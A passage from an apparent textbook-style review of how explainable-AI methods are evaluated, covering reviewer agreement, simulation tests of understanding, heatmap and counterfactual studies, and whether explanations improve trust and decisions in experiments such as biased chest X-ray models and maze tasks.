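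Models agree more on narrower questions. Karvetski and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for sixty specific patterns in forecasters' rationales, such as oversimplifying a complex situation. The models agreed with a kappa of 0.59. The human raters' kappa of 0.24 was for how useful they judged a rationale overall, so the comparison doesn't prove that models are more reliable reviewers. It may just be easier to agree on whether a text oversimplifies than on how useful it is.

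### Noise to remove or information to keep

People who regard disagreement as noise will want more reviewers. With a single-reviewer ICC of 0.066, the average of nine reviewers has a reliability of a little under 0.4, and reaching 0.8 would take about 57 reviewers. Recruiting that many is expensive but possible online, and their average gives a stable estimate of what a typical member of the pool thinks.

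But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. Adding more raters would not remove the forecasters' shared liking for long rationales. An average can also hide disagreement between groups. If five compliance officers give Alex's chart a 5 and five people from customer service give it a 1, the average is 3, which makes the chart look mediocre even though nobody rated it that way. The bank would learn more from each group's average.

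Muscato and colleagues argue that disagreement carries information, particularly on subjective matters such as what makes a post hateful. If one of three annotators highlights a word, a majority vote discards it, whereas their method gives it a weight of one third. The method also keeps the proportions in which annotators chose each label. Language models trained on this graded data generally did better than those trained on majority votes, though the gains were uneven. On the English posts, the best accuracy was 70.4% with either kind of data. On the Portuguese posts, it was 91.8% with graded data and 90.4% with majority votes. The models trained on graded data also came closer to the spread of annotators' labels. This shows that a model can learn how people disagree, but it doesn't show that the minority's judgments were justified.

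Low agreement alone doesn't show which of the two views is right, because careless answers and thoughtful differences of opinion both produce scattered ratings. Asking the same reviewers to rate the explanations again after a few weeks would help. A reviewer who ranks them in the same order both times has a stable standard, even if nobody shares it. If the order changes, the first ratings were mostly noise, and there is no benefit in keeping every one.

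Agreement also depends on whether people are asked what an explanation contains or how good it is. Before the film study, two of the researchers independently read 180 of the texts and noted whether each contained certain kinds of information, such as the viewer's history or details of the recommendation. They agreed perfectly, though it must have helped that they had designed the categories themselves. The participants, who rated how good the explanations were, hardly agreed at all, with an alpha of about 0.1.

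## Whether explanations improve understanding, and how that is tested

A reviewer can rate an explanation without understanding the model, so researchers need questions with right answers to test understanding. After the bank's loan officers study attribution charts from the credit network, for example, the bank could test them in several ways.

- **Forward simulation:** an officer sees a new applicant's six values and predicts the network's output, for instance whether the score will reach 50. The answer is correct if it matches the network, even if the network is wrong about the applicant.
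- **Counterfactual simulation:** the officer sees an applicant, the score and the explanation, then predicts the output after a change, such as one more loan. In another version, the officer has to find a change that would alter the output.
- **Stating the rule:** the officer writes down what drives the scores, and researchers compare the answer with the true rule.
- **Self-rating:** the officer says how well they understand the network, usually on a scale of five or seven points.

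The first three methods measure demonstrated understanding, while self-rating measures perceived understanding. Those three also require different abilities, since an officer may predict scores well but be unable to say how.

Results also depend on what people see before the test. In the invented loans model, one applicant's bar could not show whether another loan would help. An officer who has seen charts for applicants with one to five loans can work this out by comparing the bars. Because loans do not interact with other features in this model, the differences between the bars show that a second loan adds 15 points and a fourth subtracts 5.

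### The gain from an explanation

People can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, because they know the subject or have seen some of its past outputs. The benefit of an explanation is therefore a difference:

gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

If officers who studied the charts predict 78% of outputs correctly, and officers who studied the same applicants and scores without charts predict 75%, the gain is 3 percentage points. The gain can also be negative.

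An explanation can inflate the gain by giving away the answer. If Alex's chart is on the screen when an officer predicts Alex's score, the officer can subtract 14 from the baseline of 45 and answer 31 without learning anything about the network. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme hypothetical case, an attribution method that encodes only the model's prediction. Such a method would earn a perfect score in this kind of test but teach people nothing.

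Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by explaining some cases and testing people on others. They also measured a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations, and required an answer for every test case. Without that requirement, a method that explains only a few easy cases can look good because people skip the rest.

As their remaining safeguard, the researchers balanced the test cases so that the model was wrong on about half of them. One of their models labelled about 81% of film reviews correctly, so a person who ignored the model and judged the reviews well could match its labels about 81% of the time. On the balanced cases, this strategy does no better than chance.

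In counterfactual simulation, the explanation can stay on the screen because it concerns the original case, not the changed one. Some formats still reveal the answer, however. An ICE curve for the number of loans shows the model's prediction after one more loan, so the test would show whether people can read the curve, but not necessarily whether they understand the model.

### Apartment prices and visible coefficients

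One of the early large experiments used models simple enough to show in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000 to the predicted price. Anyone who sees all the coefficients can in principle calculate the prediction.

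The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two features or eight and had either visible or hidden coefficients. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same eight features listed, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for new ones. The researchers measured the gap:

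simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess|

People who saw the two coefficients of the smaller model predicted its output with significantly lower errors than the other groups. People who saw all eight coefficients had the highest errors, even higher than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned to test this second result, but it appeared again in their next experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median. Both displays were completely faithful, but seeing eight coefficients apparently made people worse at predicting the model. A likely reason is that people without coefficients guessed from the practice examples, while people with eight tried to do a long sum in their heads.

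The experiment also tested whether people could spot a mistake by the model. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced this apartment because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In both experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not.

Two later experiments, which brought the total to 3,800 participants, suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. When people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual layout, the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't essentially disappeared. In Speith and colleagues' terms, a display can make people better at predicting a model but worse at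 assessing it.

### Five methods and 32 students

Most models are too complex to show in full, so Hase and Bansal tested methods that explain single predictions. They used one neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw explanations from one of five methods:

- LIME approximates the model around one case with a weighted sum of features.
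- Anchor gives a short rule that makes the prediction very likely, such as the presence of a certain word.
- Prototype classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one.
- Decision Boundary changes the case step by step until the prediction flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. For forward simulation, they studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and repeated the test. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted the output for altered cases, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly about 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census records.

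The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
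| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). One of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance even if no method worked, so the evidence for these two is modest. The evidence against the others is also weak, because the 32 students completed 39 tests across ten combinations of method and data, or about four per combination, and most of the estimates have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points.

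Every method has a positive figure for counterfactual simulation, but the forward figures average about zero. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may help only when people see them beside the case in question. The forward test also required people to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some found difficult. Practice could also have raised the counterfactual figures, since everyone answered the same questions twice and always saw the explanations the second time. But people also repeated the questions in the forward test and didn't improve on average, so practice is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

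Two of the film reviews show why explaining one prediction may or may not help people anticipate another. The model had classified the first, a mostly scathing review, as positive. LIME identified "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, and both remained in the altered version. With LIME or Prototype explanations, people correctly answered that the prediction would stay the same five out of six times, compared with three out of six before. The second review called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave this word as the condition for the positive prediction. The altered review replaced it with "teary". Anchor's rule applies only when the word is present, so it gave no information about the new version. Only seven of 13 answers were right after explanations, and no method improved on its earlier result.

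Students also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". They rated Composite among the best, at 5.1 for census records, although its gain there was only 0.3 points. Ratings did not reliably predict whether a student would answer the counterfactual question correctly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. There may be a small relationship, but the data do not support using ratings in place of a test.

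### Heatmaps that help with wolves but not with foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment on heatmaps and gave each person only one kind of explanation to avoid practice effects. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each combination of task and condition. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times and could look back at the images they had studied during the tests.

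One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of what stands out to the eye in an image, which contained no information about the model. This tested whether people do better simply because a colourful picture makes them pay more attention. Each of the other groups saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods.

The three tasks represented different uses of explanations. The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this flaw. The second distinguished two families of leaves, which few lay people can tell apart. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out when it would fail. The researchers balanced the dog and fox images so that the model was wrong about half of them.

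Colin and colleagues report each method's usefulness as a ratio to the accuracy without heatmaps. Averaging their accuracies over the three rounds and subtracting gives the gain in percentage points:

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
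| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
| Gradient × Input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Map unrelated to the model | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad produced statistically significant gains in accuracy for huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with foxes. The maps unrelated to the model improved accuracy little or not at all, so extra attention cannot account for the large gains.

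Saliency had the smallest gain on the first task and nearly the largest on the second, so a reviewer who tested it on huskies and one who tested it on leaves could in good faith reach opposite verdicts. A computed faithfulness score would not have settled the disagreement, because the methods that scored better on the researchers' perturbation measure did not help people more, and if anything helped them slightly less.

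Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the fox task because they show where to look but not what to look for. A bright patch on a fox's ear does not show whether the model responds to the ear's width, shape or colour. Location is enough when the animals appear against different backgrounds, but two kinds of fox have ears in the same place. The researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports their explanation. But they had only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

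### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

The heatmap methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness, so comparing them could not show how much faithfulness itself matters. In March 2026, Baer and colleagues reported an experiment that varied only faithfulness, which they call correctness. They used invented data and a simulated AI whose decision rule they knew exactly.

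Each item was a jagged curve of 200 points, to which the researchers had added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the added one by eye. A heatmap marked its location but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so people could not tell the class from the heatmap alone.

The researchers made the heatmap less correct by shifting it sideways. At 85% correctness, 85% of the highlighted region covered the decisive feature and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch next to it. The heatmaps looked equally convincing at every level. The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each worked with one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's classification of 20 curves and learned the right answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random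 guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It differed little between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20. They could not tell whether accuracy was lower at 85% than at 100%, because the difference of 0.066 could reflect a substantial loss or none. They suggest that a heatmap is of little use below a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. The data are consistent with this, but also with a fairly steady decline that stops when accuracy nears chance, since accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100%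 to 85% and from 85% to 70%.

The average for fully correct heatmaps combines two clusters of people. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

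The experiment does not show why so many people failed with fully correct heatmaps. Some may not have understood what the heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, for example that the AI focused on the "hot areas", and not the curve underneath. Six of them had seen fully correct heatmaps.

The people who could state the rule were often not the ones who predicted well, so a written exam and a prediction test would select different people. With fully correct heatmaps, 14 of the 51 people named the right rule, and 12 of these were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other 11 good predictors, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. They may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, or they may have held a false theory that happened to give good predictions. At 85%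 correctness, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them made at least 16 correct predictions.

The experiment does not measure how much an explanation helps, because every group saw a heatmap. If people without one would have scored 0.50, fully correct heatmaps raised scores by 0.19. If they would have scored 0.60 (an invented figure), the gain was only 0.09, and the 55% heatmaps lowered scores. The true baseline seems closer to 0.50, since the researchers hid the decisive feature among similar shapes, but they did not test it. They also cannot tell whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

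### When people think they understand

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% still agreed.

Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 for the five questions. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Even in the fully correct group, ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who already predicted well.

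Part of this pattern is inevitable. If everyone in a group guessed on 20 two-way questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112. The standard deviations for the 70% and 55% groups, 0.131 and 0.125, are barely higher, so most of the differences between those people were luck, which no self-rating could track. The 85% group is more informative because its members did differ in skill, yet their self-ratings barely predicted who was good. With about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so the contrast with the fully correct group needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

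The illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002, is people's tendency to overestimate how deeply they understand how something works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

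Chromik and four colleagues applied this procedure to AI explanations in an experiment reported in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021). They used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which red and blue shading showed how much each value had raised or lowered the predicted risk according to SHAP. They could load other requests and try out invented ones. Forty people, mostly students, took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online on their own. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

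| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group's ratings of their own understanding had risen significantly by the second rating, but by the end they were lower than before the group had seen any explanation. A researcher who had stopped after the second rating would have concluded that the explanations helped. In the moderated group, 63% of people lowered their ratings after first exploring the explanations, as did 72% of the online group.

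Participants had learned only a little. Those with a moderator answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and those online answered 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. The online group spent less than four minutes exploring the table, compared with almost ten for the moderated group. The online participants were more confident in their predictions, even though their predictions were further from the right answers on average.

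Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how people with a shallow understanding of a model can believe they understand it fully. They looked for unusual colours and built rules from a few cases, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk", sometimes missing another feature that mattered. Some assumed that a feature must always affect the prediction in the same direction and called the model illogical when it did not. They would have made the same mistake with the loans model, where a second loan helps and a fourth hurts.

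The falling ratings are not clear evidence of an illusion. Most of the online group's drop came after people saw their results, and anyone who learns that they got three out of eight right may lower their rating, whatever they thought of the explanations. The experiment also had no group that went through the same steps without explanations, so it does not show whether the explanations caused the overconfidence. The online group's starting rating of 4.33, given before anyone had explained how the model worked, suggests that much of the overconfidence was already there.

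The size of a fall in someone's self-rated understanding also may not show how much they misunderstood about the model. Meyers (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain one phenomenon can also show people that they understand an unrelated one less well than they thought. A loan officer who struggles to explain a zipper might therefore lower their rating of how well they understand the credit network without learning anything about it. Asking people to explain the model before they rate their understanding may make the ratings more realistic, but it cannot replace a test with right answers.

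Many studies still rely on people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people viewed charts about AI models with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised ratings of understanding by an estimated 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43). This is good evidence that people felt they understood more, but it doesn't show whether they could have predicted the models' behavior any better.

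Ratings and tests have given different results for counterfactual explanations too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people consistently report understanding more with the usual kind, which gives one new value for each changed feature, but that several experiments found no improvement in tests. In its own experiment, these explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with no explanation, but counterfactuals that gave a range of values did. Alex, for example, might learn that any on-time payment rate from 90% to 100% would be enough, instead of only that 93% would be (these figures are invented). Ranges may have helped because they show more about how the model treats applicants similar to Alex.

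### How the choice of test can reverse the verdict

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, which found that user studies often produce inconsistent results. Some of the inconsistency comes from differences in the explanations being compared, the data and the people. But even when these stay the same, a different test can favour a different explanation.

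*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two common ways of summarising a whole model, a small decision tree and a list of weights. In the tree, the answers to a few questions about a case lead to a prediction. With the list, the reader multiplies each weight by the matching attribute of the case and adds the results. Both approximated neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers replaced these categories with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not use what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

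The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of both. They predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with the explanation visible for some and hidden for others. In another 40 cases, they tried to change one attribute so that the network would give the other answer. The researchers excluded 300 other people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to readers who could already use the display.

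| Test | Decision tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the type of mushroom with the explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the type of wine with the explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change one attribute to get the other type of wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The tree did better in the first test and the weights in the other two. The subject mattered as well as the task, since the mushroom data contained more of the abrupt, nonlinear patterns that suit a tree. Hiding the explanation had a clear effect of its own on people with the tree, whose scores fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine when they had to work from memory. People with the weights did about equally well either way, apparently because they remembered which attributes mattered, whereas the tree's exact thresholds were harder to recall.

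A high score with the tree visible is also limited evidence of understanding. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so someone could score 90% by following its branches, without remembering anything or forming any idea of the network as a whole. Alex's chart had a more serious version of this problem, because the reader could add up the bars. The difference between the scores with the tree visible and hidden is also not a gain in the formula's sense, because the people who worked from memory had already studied the explanation. The study did not test anyone who had never seen one.

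In the third test, people had to choose both an attribute and a new value, so success rates below 50% do not mean that they did worse than guessing. Still, people with the tree changed the network's answer for only about one wine in four. They could predict an output by following the branches down, but to change it they had to work backwards from the answer they wanted, and crossing a threshold in the tree did not always change the network's answer.

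If the bank's officers will have the explanation with them whenever they see an applicant, it makes sense to test them with it visible. If they will see it only once, in a training course, the bank should hide it during the test, and might then prefer the weights. If they will advise applicants like Alex on how to get a better score, neither prediction test is enough, because an officer can predict scores well and still suggest changes that don't raise them.

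## Whether explanations improve trust and decisions

The bank cares whether its officers understand the network mainly because it wants them to approve the right applicants. People often recommend explanations to increase users' trust in a model, but an officer who trusts the network more will probably follow more of its bad advice as well as its good advice. Whether her decisions improve depends on how accurate the network is compared with her, and on whether the explanation helps her notice when the network is wrong.

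### When following the model helps

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) classifies decisions by whether the model is right and whether the person accepts its answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting a right answer or correcting a wrong one. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means failing to accept a right one. An officer who accepts eight out of ten wrong recommendations has an over-reliance rate of 80%.

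Suppose an officer and the network disagree about 20 of 100 applicants, and the network is right about 12 of them. An explanation leads her to accept the network's answer in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. On average, she corrects six mistakes and makes four new ones, a gain of two correct decisions. If the network had been right about only eight of the 20, the same explanation would have left her with two fewer correct decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, relying on a model indiscriminately helps only if the model is more accurate than the person. In the first case, an explanation that let her tell the network's good advice from its bad advice could have helped her correct all 12 of her mistakes.

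Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation was informative. The officer would have gained the same two decisions from a meaningless phrase that made her more compliant, and four by always following the network. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this problem throughout earlier research on explanations. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system's help, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. In the New York apartment experiment, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model's were off by $200,000.

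When the answer is a number, people can follow a model partway. The study of pregnancy scans measured this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the model's, divided by the initial gap between the two. It doesn't depend on the right answer, so the same weight can mean a better estimate for one person and a worse one for another. Suppose two officers value a house that later sells for $300,000, and the model's estimate is $260,000 (all figures are invented).

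| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $200,000 | $310,000 |
| Final estimate | $230,000 | $285,000 |
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error before seeing the model's estimate | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Error afterwards | $70,000 | $15,000 |

Both officers moved halfway towards the model's estimate, which helped A and harmed B. But B should still have given the model some weight. Moving a fifth of the way (a weight of 0.2) would have made B's final estimate exactly $300,000, because B's first estimate was too high and the model's was too low. Over many houses, such errors partly cancel. If B's errors are typically $10,000 and the model's are $20,000, and the two are unbiased and unrelated, the best weight for the model is 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2. A model that is less accurate than the person can therefore still improve a numerical estimate if the person gives it little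 weight.

### Empty explanations

The best-known experiments on trust and reliance date from before 2025. The smallest of them, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), tested whether an explanation needs any content. The idea came from an older experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, 93% agreed, almost as many as the 94% who agreed when the reason was being in a rush.

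Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother with a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed some details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app used the details to calculate things like calorie needs, and how certain each recommendation was. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine with empty explanations and all ten with real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with real ones, although the only people who agreed strongly had seen real explanations.

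The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although salad was the mother's least favorite food. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, this difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place, and it is unclear whether choosing the salad was a mistake.

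Empty or misleading explanations do not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect the AI system's reasons. A smaller share of them followed the AI than of the people who saw no explanation. This result may differ from that of the calorie app experiment because people have strong opinions about songs and none about how an app calculates calories, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

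A poor explanation can also make people trust a good system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people a system that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated its accuracy, even though they had watched it work. If those explanations were faithful, an accurate but strange account of the system led participants to underrate it.

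### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the person and the AI system are about equally accurate, so that copying the system brings little benefit. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had around 100 in each condition of each task. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The AI system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions, close to what people achieved alone in pilot tests. Participants earned a bonus for each right answer, and those judging reviews earned more if they got over 90% right, which they could not do by copying the system.

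Some people saw only the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the system most. For the law school questions, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the system's answer and confidence, which was also better than the system did alone. With highlights as well, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant change. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either.

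The flat average combined two opposite effects. Explanations for the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, accuracy on the system's mistakes rose by about 5% with explanations. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and learned to be wary of the system.

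An explanation that supports only one answer gives the reader no reason to consider another. The researchers therefore also tested explanations that supported the two most likely answers whenever the system was unsure. With these explanations, people agreed with the system's uncertain recommendations less often, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Doubting a wrong recommendation improves accuracy only if the person also knows the right answer.

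People still liked the more elaborate explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlighted phrases that a researcher had picked by hand found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. A company that relied on user surveys would have chosen the hand-picked highlights, although they did not improve accuracy.

### Heatmaps that showed the fault

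A faithful explanation should be most valuable when a model has learned something wrong, because it can show the fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps alongside the predictions.

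One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmaps could have seen that the prediction was not based on signs of pneumonia.

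Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows by how many percentage points it changed.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps appear to have recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased models (the figures in the table are rounded), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, made the loss slightly worse, or prevented more than half of it. The experiment rules out full protection for clinicians, which regulators would need in order to rely on explanations as a safeguard.

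The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. On these estimates, showing clinicians predictions without heatmaps would make them less accurate overall if more than about 20% of the predictions came from a biased model. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%, though the difference between the two thresholds is as uncertain as the effect of the heatmaps.

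Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A bright patch on a vertebra shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician has to infer that bones can reveal a patient's age and that the model is using age as a shortcut. The results do not show whether clinicians misread the heatmaps, ignored them, or noticed the odd location and trusted the model anyway, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

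### Explanations that made mistakes easy to see

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, the explanations did not make checking much easier. Someone answering a question about a passage, for instance, might need as long to read the AI's argument as to read the passage.

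They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people in total, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some people also saw a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

In the first study, the highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance and made people's final answers more accurate. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, while checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly quick.

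The other studies varied the effort and the reward. People relied on wrong answers more when the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, up, right" than when it was a highlighted path, and about as much as when they had no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze reduced over-reliance compared with a bonus of one cent. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow or that came with harder mazes.

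These results show that people can use explanations to catch errors, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Anyone can check that an exit is right by following the path to it. Alex's attribution chart can't be used to check whether Alex will repay, and it can look normal even when the score is wrong. The simulated AI also never gave a convincing path to a wrong exit. Software that can colour a path blue where it crosses a wall could also reject the answer automatically.

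The biased X-ray models partly fit this account, because their heatmaps contained evidence of the fault but left most of the work of finding it to the clinician. But effort may not be the whole explanation, since a clinician who does not know what a heatmap means could not check it even with plenty of time and a large bonus.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so the older results might hold even more strongly for its explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that these explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer, but a wrong explanation may not contain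 one.

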